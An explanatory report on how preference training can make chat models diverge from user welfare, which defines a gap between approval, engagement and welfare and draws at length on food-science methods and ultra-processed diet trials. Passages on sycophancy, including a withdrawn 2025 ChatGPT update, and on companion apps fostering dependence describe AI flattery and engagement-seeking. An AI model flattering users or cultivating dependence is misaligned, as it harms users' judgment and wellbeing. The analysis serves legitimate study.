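# When Preference-Optimized AI Models Diverge from User Welfare, and How to Measure the Gap

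## Preference, engagement and welfare as three different measurements

People use chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for programming and homework, and increasingly for help with relationships, moral questions and hard decisions. Companies train these models partly on human preferences, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more common. It is an open question whether this serves users or only makes the models more appealing to them. To settle it, researchers have to measure separately how much people like an answer, how much they use the system and how their lives go afterwards, because a single change to a model can move the three in different directions.

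### How a chat model learns from approval

A chat model is first trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, raters see several answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. As *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it, training on these marks makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as scores.

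According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers in training for correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its written rules, and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. How much user approval shapes the finished model depends on its weight relative to the other criteria.

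Ratings work well for many tasks, because a rater can usually tell on the spot whether an explanation is clear or a piece of code runs. But the consequences of advice about a marriage arrive long after the rating. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use those models over long periods.

### AI companions

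*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) defines AI companions as products that simulate an ongoing, emotionally resonant relationship and act as a friend, a partner or a source of therapeutic support. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are well-known examples. Companions express empathy, have human traits such as a name and a backstory, and adapt to the user, often by storing what the user has told them. The American Institute for Boys and Men, or AIBM (2025), distinguishes companions from general-purpose AI by their design purpose, which is attachment and not just engagement.

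Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their definition because the companies behind them have different financial incentives. Users pay less attention to this distinction. In *Social Snacks*, Ye (2026) describes Trevor, who made himself an AI girlfriend with an ordinary $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. Evidence about either kind of product can therefore bear on the other, though the difference in incentives calls for some caution.

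### What each measurement records

Immediate approval is a rating, thumbs-up or choice between answers that a user or rater gives during or just after a conversation. It records their judgment before most of the consequences occur.

Engagement is how much people use a system. Companies count messages, minutes, return visits and retention, which is the share of users who are still there after some period. They can get all of this from their logs without asking users anything. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those of the old one. It collects data on both approval (thumbs and side-by-side choices) and engagement (usage patterns). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but the company watches whether people return daily, weekly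 or monthly and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. That may often be right, but it infers usefulness from engagement rather than measuring it directly.

Approval and engagement can easily diverge. A user may press thumbs-up and leave after getting a complete answer at the first attempt, but send ten irritated messages after getting a wrong one.

Developers can also train on engagement directly. *Position* and most of the literature are concerned with approval, but *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chat model trained on a composite of observed user behaviour. Its developers acknowledge that the same method would work for a pure engagement objective. To guard against this, they gave weight to signs of therapeutic progress as well as signs of a relationship, so that retention alone would earn no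 reward.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Here it means later outcomes such as mental health, relationships, sound judgment and considered satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues list reduced regret, progress towards one's goals and more accurate beliefs among the outcomes that may appear days or weeks after a conversation. Measuring these requires following up with users, which costs far more than reading a log and yields one or two readings per person rather than the thousands a log provides. Companies therefore have plenty of data on approval and engagement but relatively little on welfare.

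### Three accounts of welfare

Which outcomes count depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) classifies the theories in a way that is still standard.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. This account fits measures based on reports of feelings, such as daily mood, anxiety or loneliness. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body that issues guidance for official statistics, notes that such reports are most accurate over a short period such as the past 24 hours. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism with the experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked without your knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. The same objection applies to AI companions, because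 a hedonist would value the comfort of a simulated friendship as much as that of a real one, provided the comfort lasts.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, economists took to this view because choices can reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. The simplest version of the theory counts whatever a person wants at the moment, which leaves little room for approval and welfare to conflict. On this version, if a user picks answer B over answer A, B is presumably better for that user.

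Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows why few philosophers equate welfare with the sum of satisfied desires. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, and going without it would soon become very painful, but you always have an ample supply. On the simple view, the injection has made you better off, since you now satisfy a powerful desire every day. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers a version based on global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. In that version, the injection does not make you better off, because you wish you had never become an addict.

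The account based on considered desires is therefore the one that matters for chat models. The outcomes that fit it are life satisfaction, regret, and whether people endorse, on reflection, how they use a system. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute defends the link between life satisfaction and considered desires, arguing that life satisfaction theories of welfare are indistinguishable from the global desire theory, though it rejects both. Researchers can reuse existing life satisfaction questions, since close to 90% of OECD member states already collect this data in national surveys. One weakness of the measure is that people judge their lives against the alternatives they can imagine. A user who has never had a close friend may be quite satisfied with a companion app and still be missing a good deal.

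Objective list theories name goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his list of bad things includes being deceived or manipulated. Friendship is another common entry. A study based on this account could measure time with other people, the accuracy of a user's beliefs, the quality of a decision, or physical health. Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some questionnaires fall between the accounts. The PERMA Profiler, which Anderson and colleagues recommend, measures listed goods through self-report: positive emotion, engagement in the sense of absorption, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

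Researchers can study chatbots without choosing among these theories, but they need to report each outcome separately. If mood, life satisfaction and friendships all decline, welfare has fallen under every theory. But if mood improves while friendships shrink, whether welfare has fallen depends on the theory, and readers couldn't see that from a single averaged score.

### The gap between two versions of a model

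Suppose a company has a model, version A, and changes it to produce version B. Researchers assign users to one or the other at random and take all three measurements. Write ΔP for average approval under B minus average approval under A, and ΔE and ΔW for the same differences in engagement and welfare. There is a gap when

(ΔP > 0 or ΔE > 0) and ΔW ≤ 0.

In words, the change raises approval or engagement without raising welfare. The definition uses only the sign of each change because the three quantities have no common unit, and nobody knows how to convert, for example, thumbs-up ratings into points of life satisfaction.

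| Approval (ΔP) | Engagement (ΔE) | Welfare (ΔW) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | Benign: users like B more, use it more and fare better |
| up | down | up | Benign: B solves the problem faster, so people need it less |
| up | up | unchanged or down | Gap on both cheap measures |
| up | unchanged or down | unchanged or down | Gap in approval: B pleases without helping |
| unchanged or down | up | unchanged or down | Gap in engagement: people use B more without liking it more |
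| down | down | up | Reverse case: B helps, but a company that selects on approval or engagement would discard it |

An example from Anderson and colleagues shows how a gap between preference and welfare could arise from answers that look harmless one at a time. A user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Version B replies that the other person is probably just busy, which is comforting, may well be true, and would do well in any single comparison. Over several weeks of such replies, the user puts off looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of single answers don't capture that delay. In the reverse case, an answer is unpleasant but helps the user, much as the discomfort of hard exercise, another of their examples, is part of what does a person good.

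The definition compares two versions of a model, so there can be a gap between A and B even if both are better for people than no chatbot. A model's popularity is not evidence of a gap until someone compares the model with another. ΔW is an average, so it can be zero when B helps some users and harms others. A study that detects no difference in welfare does not show that the difference is zero, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

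### Why sycophancy and dependence are not yet harm

Discussion of approval-based training focuses mainly on two kinds of behaviour, one by the model and one by the user. The model's is sycophancy, which is agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. The AI company Anthropic describes it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Anderson and colleagues distinguish it from empathy. A model can comfort a person who is angry at a sister without agreeing that the sister is to blame.

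Showing that a model's answers are sycophantic does not establish a loss of welfare, because users may discount the flattery or the matter may be trivial. That requires evidence of how the answers affected people. Users in the A/B test of the April 2025 ChatGPT update liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it judged the model too sycophantic, but its account contains no measurement of how users fared. The episode therefore shows that approval can rise along with sycophancy, but leaves ΔW unknown.

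A person is dependent on a system when they keep seeking it out and find it hard to stop, even though their enjoyment or benefit no longer matches how much they seek it. Dependence differs from mere reliance. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

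Even true dependence doesn't prove that a person is worse off, though it is a good reason to measure their welfare. A habit that has stopped doing someone good may be no worse for them than whatever they would have done instead. On a hedonist view, Parfit's addict, who has a steady supply of the drug and feels no pain, has lost nothing. AIBM observes that the risks seem to concentrate in heavy users, who are often isolated and vulnerable, but people in that position may have been doing badly before they started using the app.

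### The comparison with food

Food scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. People can find a food delicious, eat a lot of it and become less healthy, or eat a lot of something they rate as merely acceptable. So researchers ask people to rate a food's pleasantness, weigh how much they eat, and measure their health separately. They also distinguish liking a food from wanting it. Pleasantness corresponds to approval, the amount eaten to engagement, and health to welfare, but only loosely, because hours with a chatbot vary far more in content than grams of a given biscuit, and users supply much of that content themselves.

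Researchers and users have already compared AI to snacks and junk food. In Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, Yutong Zhang, whose team surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, calls AI companionship a "social snack". The article adds that it may be downright junk food. Ye also uses the phrase "social snack", and her interviewee Trevor joked about his "diet girlfriend". Another interviewee, Ariel, thought companies could engineer ChatGPT to make people want it more, as manufacturers do with junk food.

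These remarks are hypotheses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlational survey, and some of the most intense users it covered, those who found their use meaningful or took pride in it, scored well on well-being. Ye draws on interviews and grants that the snacks help some people through isolation. Scientific American reports an emerging view among researchers that a companion can do good or harm depending on the person, the use and the software.

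Muldoon and Parke develop this suspicion most fully, calling it the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Lonely people come to a companion app for relief, but the developer earns money from their attachment and continued use, so it can profit from prolonging their loneliness. They concede that the interests of company and user coincide to some extent, because people pay for what they value, and that the dynamic does not affect every user. They argue from incentives and do not measure how the apps affect welfare. If they are right, design changes that deepen attachment should raise engagement and leave vulnerable users no better off, or worse off. A trial in which such a change raised both retention and welfare among lonely users would count against their argument.

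## How food science measures liking and wanting

*The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* (Dicken, 2026) describes how food companies fine-tune products through extensive consumer tests so that people will keep buying them. The cheapest test is to ask someone how much they like the first mouthful. Food scientists have found several ways the answer can mislead, and have developed other measures to compensate.

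### Rating scales

The most common instrument is the nine-point hedonic scale. A participant tastes a sample and picks one of nine phrases, which run from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely". Researchers number the phrases from 1 to 9 and average the numbers. Lim (2011), in *Hedonic scaling*, traces the scale to a food institute of the US armed forces, which began work on it in 1947 because paired comparisons were too cumbersome. (Raters of chat models still make such comparisons.)

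The averages are less exact than they look. Psychologists in Chicago found in the 1950s that people don't perceive the nine phrases as evenly spaced, so a step from 5 to 6 may be smaller than a step from 8 to 9. Strictly speaking, the scores only rank foods. The scale was already popular when this was discovered, and nobody revised it. People also avoid the two extreme phrases in case something better or worse comes later, which leaves about seven usable points and makes it hard to tell two very popular foods apart.

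People's ratings of a food also depend on what they compare it with. In one experiment that Lim describes, people tasted diluted and full-strength fruit juice. They rated the diluted juice lower when the researchers called all the samples fruit juice than when the researchers called the diluted ones "commercial drinks". Lim concludes that untrained tasters' scores can show which food in a test people like more, but not how much they like it in absolute terms.

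A visual analogue scale replaces the phrases with a line, usually 100 mm long, labelled at each end with words such as "not at all" and "extremely". The participant marks a point on the line, and the score is its distance from the left end in millimetres. This allows finer answers, but people avoid the ends of lines too, and Lim reports that simple category scales distinguish foods just as well.

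### From a first taste to weeks of eating

In a central location test, people taste small samples at a test site, where researchers control the portions, order and timing. In a home-use test, they take the product home and eat it as they normally would. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls*, regard the home test as more valid because the consumption is real, though researchers have much less control over it.

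A home test can also go on long enough for liking to change. Liking often falls as people tire of a food (boredom), and it can rise as an unfamiliar food becomes familiar (the mere exposure effect). Hoek, Elzerman and colleagues (2013), in *Are meat substitutes liked better over time?*, observed both. They gave 89 Dutch non-vegetarians chicken, tofu or Quorn, a meat substitute made from a fungus, to eat with a hot meal twice a week for ten weeks. Participants did not know they were getting the same product every time. On a 100 mm line, average liking fell from 81 to 68 for chicken, from 68 to 60 for tofu and from 60 to 54 for Quorn.

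Chicken was clearly the most popular at first, but by the twentieth serving the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The three products may still have differed in popularity, because with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 14 mm.

The averages also hid opposite trends within each group. Average liking for tofu fell, even though 17 of the 31 people eating it came to like it more and 13 grew bored. In the chicken group, 5 people came to like it more and 19 grew bored. These counts are rough because Hoek and colleagues included any change in liking of at least 0.1 mm per serving, or about 2 mm over the whole trial, and some of those changes may be noise.

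Participants ate about 100 g of each 150 g portion on average, and the slight decline over ten weeks was not significant. They had agreed to eat at least 50 g each time, which limited how far consumption could fall, but the result still suggests that people can come to like a food less without eating much less of it.

In *Children's liking and wanting of snack products* (Liem and Zandstra, 2009), children in Istanbul chose one of three snacks every day for three weeks. How much a child liked a snack at the start poorly predicted how often they chose it. Their liking at the end, adjusted for their initial liking, predicted this much better. But the researchers measured final liking after the children had made their choices, so eating a snack often may have changed how much the children liked it.

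### A product that wins the first taste and loses at home

Strong flavours seem particularly likely to please people at first and then lose their appeal. Hong (2025), in *How we learn to like*, reviews studies in which people at first preferred a stronger iced tea or a saltier bread, but came to prefer the milder version after repeated servings.

That could mislead a company choosing between two iced teas, a strong one, X, and a mild one, Y. In a single-taste test with invented numbers, 100 people rate both teas on the nine-point scale, and X scores 7.4 to Y's 6.8. The company then randomly assigns 200 other people to the teas, 100 to each, and has them drink a bottle a day at home for three weeks.

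| Day at home | Average liking of X | Average liking of Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.8 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 6.9 | −0.6 |
| 21 | 5.8 | 6.9 | −1.1 |

X loses about 0.08 points a day while Y hardly changes, so X's lead is gone after a week. If the company relied on the taste test, or on the first few days at home, it would launch the tea that people end up liking less.

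It could still get the answer wrong by leaving out people who quit. Suppose the 15 people who like X least, with an average rating of 4.0, quit before day 21. The other 85 would average (580 − 60) / 85, or about 6.1, instead of the full group's 5.8, so X would seem to have held up better than it did. A survey of a chatbot's remaining users would have the same bias.

### Liking and wanting

All of these ratings concern pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish pleasure, which they call liking, from the motivation to get and consume something, which they call wanting. People mostly want what they enjoy, but someone may keep reaching into a bag of crisps long after the crisps have stopped tasting especially good.

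Some evidence that liking and wanting can separate comes from brain research. According to Liem and Zandstra, Berridge's animal research suggests that wanting depends on dopamine and liking on opioids, and human studies using drugs that block one or the other have supported this.

In Liem and Zandstra's main comparison, children ate the same snack every day for three weeks. They rated how much they liked it on a row of five faces, and how much they wanted to eat it right now on a five-point scale. Wanting fell for every snack, while liking fell only for the large bars and held steady for the small snacks. *Food Liking but Not Wanting Decreases* reports the opposite pattern in women with overweight or obesity who lost at least 5% of their weight. They liked the foods less, but their measured wanting did not fall. The strength of this second result depends on how the researchers measured wanting.

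### The Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire

Food scientists have measured liking and wanting with the Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire, a computer task with two parts. *Assessing the Overlap Between Three Measures of Food Reward* (Arumäe, Kreegipuu and Vainik, 2019) describes a typical version. In the first part, the participant looks at pictures of 16 foods, which are sweet or savoury and high or low in fat. For each picture, she marks one 100 mm line to show how pleasant it would be to taste some of the food now, and another to show how much she wants it now. Her average ratings on the two questions are her explicit liking and explicit wanting scores. Since she doesn't taste anything, the liking score measures the pleasure she expects.

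In the second part, she sees 96 pairs of foods and presses a key as fast as she can to show which one she most wants to eat. The computer records her choices and, without drawing attention to it, her response times. The usual implicit wanting score combines the two, so a type of food scores highly if she chooses it often and quickly.

This score is relative because each choice is for one food over another. If someone's appetite for all the foods fell by the same amount, she could make the same choices and get the same score. The women who lost weight may therefore have wanted food less in general without this showing in their scores.

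### Working for another portion

The relative reinforcing value task measures wanting by how hard someone will work. In the version used in *The consequences of exercise-induced weight loss on food reinforcement*, the participant sits in a room with two computers, each running a game like a slot machine. One earns her favourite healthy snack and the other her favourite unhealthy one, and she can switch between them whenever she likes. At first she gets a point for every four mouse clicks, and five points buy a portion of about 60 kcal. The price then doubles to eight clicks a point, then sixteen, and so on up to 1,024. The nth portion of a food therefore costs

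20 × 2^(n−1) clicks,

which is 20 for the first portion and 5,120 for the ninth. She plays until she no longer wants to work for either food, and the researchers count how much work she did for each.

*The accelerator, the brake, and the terrain* describes a paper questionnaire that asks people how many portions of a food they would buy at rising prices. The breakpoint is the first price at which they would buy none.

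Clicking is tedious, so people have little reason to do the task unless they want the food. But how hard they work also depends heavily on the alternative. In *The Effect of Financial Scarcity on Reinforcer Pathology*, participants could work either for snacks or for time with magazines, puzzles and games. Someone who finds the puzzles dull will work harder for crisps, even if they don't want crisps more than other people do. Similarly, a person with nothing else to do in the evening may spend hours with a chatbot they don't much want to use.

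*Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related Cues* raised the number of presses required for fruit gradually, from 4 to 12, but doubled the number required for snacks at each step, from 4 to 64. Because of this difference, an equal number of presses for the two foods would not show that a person wanted them equally.

### Do these tasks really measure wanting?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they partly measure liking. People choose the food they expect to enjoy and work harder for it. The best evidence for this objection comes from Arumäe and colleagues, who tested 39 women twice, once after a fast of at least six hours and once after breakfast. Ratings of liking and wanting correlated at 0.92, about as high as one would expect from asking the same question twice.

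Fasting also raised wanting and liking together in the Estonian study. Wanting was 53 mm after the fast and 32 mm after breakfast, and liking was 55 mm and 39 mm. According to *Food packaging cues influence taste perception and increase effort provision*, earlier research had found that going without food increases wanting but does not change liking. Liking might have risen here because the women were rating expected pleasure, and food sounds nicer to a hungry person.

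Defenders of the distinction can reply that the problem is with asking people, not the distinction itself. *Assessing food appeal and desire to eat* explains that Graham Finlayson, who led the development of the Leeds task, used forced choices because people may be unable to tell liking from wanting, and because wanting may be unconscious. On this view, researchers should look at what people do.

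The behavioural measures in the Estonian study give this reply only limited support. The women also squeezed a grip sensor to show how much they wanted each food, and their force correlated about as strongly with liking (0.49) as with wanting (0.50). However, they were told to squeeze in proportion to their motivation, so this was partly another rating. Response times had almost no correlation with liking, as a pure measure of wanting might, but they didn't change with hunger, as a measure of wanting should. They averaged 1,208 milliseconds after the fast and 1,211 after breakfast. Arumäe and colleagues analysed raw response times rather than the usual score that combines them with choices, so their result is stronger evidence against response times alone than against the whole task.

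It seems that liking and wanting are distinct but that a single session of ratings can't reliably separate them. Researchers learn more by changing something, such as how often people eat a food, and seeing whether one measure changes without the other. Even Liem and Zandstra's result would be stronger if they had measured the children's wanting by effort as well as by ratings. Researchers have since applied measures of both liking and wanting to AI, in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking models.

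### Two definitions of palatable food

Similar trouble arises over the word "palatable". Oosterlinck and Segers (2026), in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, distinguish two ways of defining it. One is to ask people how pleasant a food is. The other is to look at its ingredients, as Tera Fazzino and colleagues did when they set thresholds for "hyper-palatable" food. A food qualifies if it meets any one of these:

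- **Fat and sodium:** more than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight.
- **Fat and sugar:** more than 20% of calories from fat, and more than 20% from simple sugars.
- **Carbohydrate and sodium:** more than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20% sodium by weight.

Fat has 9 kcal per gram, so a 100 g ready meal with 300 kcal and 10 g of fat gets 30% of its calories from fat. If it also has 0.4 g of sodium, or 0.40% of its weight, it is hyper-palatable by the first rule, even if everyone who tries it finds it bland. A ripe strawberry meets none of the rules because it has almost no fat or sodium, though many people find strawberries delicious.

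The definitions disagree because ratings describe an eater's response, while the thresholds describe a food's composition. A rating changes with hunger and repetition, as it did for the Dutch chicken, even when the recipe stays the same. The thresholds also leave out texture and aroma, and Oosterlinck and Segers consider it an open question whether the thresholds should account for added flavourings. But researchers can apply them to thousands of foods in a database, whereas tasters can only rate a few.

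Some researchers have used the amount people eat as a measure of palatability. That makes it circular to say that people overeat a food because it is palatable. When researchers measured pleasantness and intake separately in feeding trials, the pleasantness ratings did not explain the overeating.

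## Feeding trials that separate pleasantness, intake and health

The best known of these feeding trials took place in 2018 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) describes the trial, which tested whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. NOVA, the most widely used classification, defines ultra-processed foods as industrial products made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients, such as starches, oils and protein isolates, plus additives. Examples include soft drinks, mass-produced bread and chicken nuggets. Surveys had linked diets high in these foods to obesity, but nobody had tested the link in a randomised trial.

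### Four weeks on a hospital ward

Ten men and ten women lived on a ward for 28 days. Each ate both diets, spending two weeks on each, in random order. In this crossover design, researchers compare each person's results on the two diets, so it doesn't matter that some people have bigger appetites than others.

Ultra-processed foods supplied 81% of the calories in one diet and none in the other. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sodium, fibre and, in the main meals, sugar. They served about twice as much food as each person needed, allowed up to an hour per meal and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted. Staff then weighed the leftovers. Participants knew the study compared processed and unprocessed food, but the researchers told them it was not about weight loss, kept their daily weights from them and dressed them in loose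 clothes.

| Measurement | Ultra-processed diet compared with unprocessed diet |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness of meals | Difference of 4.8 points out of 100, not significant (p = 0.13) |
| Hunger and fullness | No significant difference |
| Eating speed | 17 kcal a minute faster |
| Intake | 508 kcal a day higher (p = 0.0001) |
| Body weight | Gain of 0.9 kg, against a loss of 0.9 kg |
| Body fat | Gain of 0.4 kg, against a loss of 0.3 kg |
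| Glucose tolerance | No significant difference |

Anyone who had only the pleasantness and hunger ratings would have judged the two menus about equal. Staff found the difference in intake by weighing the plates. But intake could not show how the food affected people's health, and the health measures gave mixed results. Weight and fat changed within two weeks, while glucose tolerance did not. Hall and colleagues suggest that the participants' daily hour of light cycling may have protected their glucose tolerance.

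The pleasantness result is weaker than the intake result. Participants rated the meals after the first bite, on only two days of each diet. The difference in ratings had a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 11, so there may have been a modest difference in pleasantness that the trial was too small to detect. The trial still shows that people can eat 500 kcal a day more on one menu than on another without finding it much nicer.

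### Objections to the trial

Hall and colleagues did not include a washout (a break between diets that lets the effects of the first one fade) because they wanted to keep participants from dropping out, and none did. The order of the diets made no significant difference (p = 0.64). In the final week of each diet, when any carry-over should have been weaker, the gap in intake was still 459 kcal a day.

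A more serious worry is that the effect was wearing off. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kcal a day. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, extrapolate from this decline and conclude that the gap would have nearly closed within two more weeks. Intake on the unprocessed diet was also falling, by 7.7 kcal a day, though this decline was not significant, and their forecast seems to assume that it would have stayed level. If the gap was 508 kcal at the midpoint and shrank by 25.5 − 7.7 = 17.8 kcal a day, it would have been about 390 kcal on day 14 and closed 22 days later. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, since both go well beyond two weeks of data, but the trial can't show that the effect lasts.

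The effect was also missing on the one day a week that each participant spent in a respiratory chamber, a room for measuring how much energy a person burns. On those days people ate 2,651 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 kcal on the unprocessed one (p = 0.75). The reason may be the confinement, or it may be the menu, since the researchers served meals in the chamber that they did not serve on other days. The 508 kcal figure is therefore an average for particular menus in a particular place, and other ultra-processed menus could produce a larger gap or none.

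Rutigliani and colleagues also note that people on the unprocessed diet lost weight even though they apparently ate slightly more energy than they burned. The reviewers suspect that some of the change was water, glycogen and gut contents. Hall and colleagues had proposed that the body absorbs less energy from food rich in insoluble fibre, perhaps 330 kcal a day less in this case. If so, the true difference in intake was larger than 508 kcal. Both explanations could be true, and the changes in body fat suggest that the weight change was not all water.

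The two diets were less closely matched than they looked. The ultra-processed meals were low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved a fibre supplement in the drinks. With drinks included, both sets of meals had an energy density of about 1.03 kcal per gram. Without them, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram, nearly twice the 1.06 of the unprocessed meals. This difference matters because drinks do little to fill people up. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein (14% of calories against 15.6%). If people eat until they have had enough protein, the lower protein could explain at most about half of the extra intake.

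Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalyzed the 1,680 meals from the trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight (an extra 726 g a day) but took in 330 kcal a day less. All 20 participants ate a greater weight of food on that diet. Which diet people ate more of therefore depends on whether one counts grams or calories. Similarly, two chatbots might rank differently by minutes of use than by number of messages.

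Foods with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables, made up about half the weight of what people ate on the unprocessed diet. Brunstrom and colleagues, including Hall, propose that people accepted fewer calories to get vitamins and minerals. They formed this hypothesis after the trial, which did not vary vitamins, so it is less secure than the finding about weight and calories.

### Varying one feature at a time

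The 2019 trial compared whole diets, so it could not show which feature made people eat more. In Hall's next trial at the NIH, participants eat four diets for a week each, in random order. The researchers matched the diets for carbohydrate, fat, protein, fibre, sugar and sodium, but varied their energy density and share of hyper-palatable foods, as defined by Fazzino's thresholds. Hall's 2024 slides, *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, report interim results for 18 of a planned 36 people.

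| Diet | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Calories from hyper-palatable foods | Daily intake compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 kcal more (p = 0.11) |
| Ultra-processed, high in energy density only | 1.90 | 56% | about 630 kcal more (p < 0.0001) |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% | about 200 kcal more (p = 0.07) |

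People ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the last diet than on the first, and most of the increase came with the rise in energy density. They again rated no diet as significantly more pleasant than the others. The trial is a weaker test of hyper-palatability, because even the diets labelled "low" in hyper-palatable foods got more than half their calories from them. The NIH has since completed the trial, but Rutigliani and colleagues did not include it among the published trials they knew of in June 2026, so the full results were probably still unpublished then.

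Eating speed did not differ significantly between these four diets, though it had in the 2019 trial. To test whether speed alone could change intake, Forde, Heuven and colleagues at Wageningen University in the Netherlands gave 41 healthy adults two diets for 14 days each, with a two-week break between them (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, 2025). Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and had the same energy density, but one consisted of foods with textures that people eat quickly and the other of foods that take more chewing. To keep participants from changing their behaviour, the researchers told them the study was about types of protein.

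Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet (95% interval 221 to 517), and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks. They rated how much they liked their first bite of every meal, which gives much better data on liking than the NIH had in 2019. Average liking was about 70 mm on a 100 mm line for both diets. The slow diet had less fat (22% of calories against 33%), but a difference of about 310 kcal a day remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

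Body weight did not differ significantly between the diets, but two weeks was barely long enough to detect the consequences of the lower intake. Eating 369 kcal less a day for 14 days adds up to about 5,200 kcal, or about 0.55 kg of body fat at the 9,300 kcal per kilogram that Hall and colleagues use. Ordinary changes in body water can easily hide a difference that small. A body scan, which measures fat more directly, showed a loss of 0.43 kg on the slow diet.

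Speed and energy density multiply each other:

calories per minute = grams per minute × calories per gram.

Forde, Mars and de Graaf (2020), in *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, calculated how much food and energy people consumed per minute in the 2019 trial. People ate 37 g (48 kcal) a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 30 g (31 kcal) on the unprocessed one. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate about a quarter more food per minute and each gram had about a quarter more calories, so they took in calories more than 50% faster.

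These trials do not show whether processing matters once texture is held constant. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises a Singapore trial that varied both. Fifty people ate four lunches on separate days, one for each combination of texture (soft or hard) and processing (ultra-processed or minimally processed). They ate 21–26% less of the hard meals, and texture affected intake more than processing did. Dicken objects that the meals labelled ultra-processed in a single-meal trial of this kind were only 29% and 52% ultra-processed, which would make any effect of processing harder to detect.

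A diet of ultra-processed food might also alter appetite, so that people later eat more of whatever is available. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a test of this in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate set amounts of food for two weeks, with either 81% or none of the calories from ultra-processed food and with energy density matched. They then ate freely from a buffet, and consumed about the same amount after both diets. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but this was an exploratory finding in part of a small sample.

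### A trial in which both diets helped

A dietitian would not recommend the NIH's ultra-processed menu. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial in England, which tested whether processing still matters when people eat according to official guidelines. The trial recruited 55 adults who were overweight or obese and got at least half of their calories from ultra-processed food. All meals were delivered to their homes for two eight-week periods, with a four-week break between them. The ultra-processed and minimally processed diets both followed the UK's Eatwell Guide, and participants could eat as much as they liked.

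Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference was 1.01 percentage points (95% interval 0.14 to 1.87), or about 1 kg.

Whether this counts as harm depends on what the ultra-processed diet is compared with. Marion Nestle (2025) titled her editorial on the trial "Ultra-processed diets promote excess calorie consumption". Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, replies that "excess consumption" means eating more than one burns and gaining weight, which neither diet caused. Participants reported eating 327 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the minimally processed one, but 290 kcal a day less than before the trial. Nestle's title is defensible as a comparison of the two diets but misleading as a claim that people ate more than they burned. In the notation used earlier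 for two versions of a chat model, ΔW was negative for a switch from the minimally processed to the ultra-processed diet, even though people lost weight on both.

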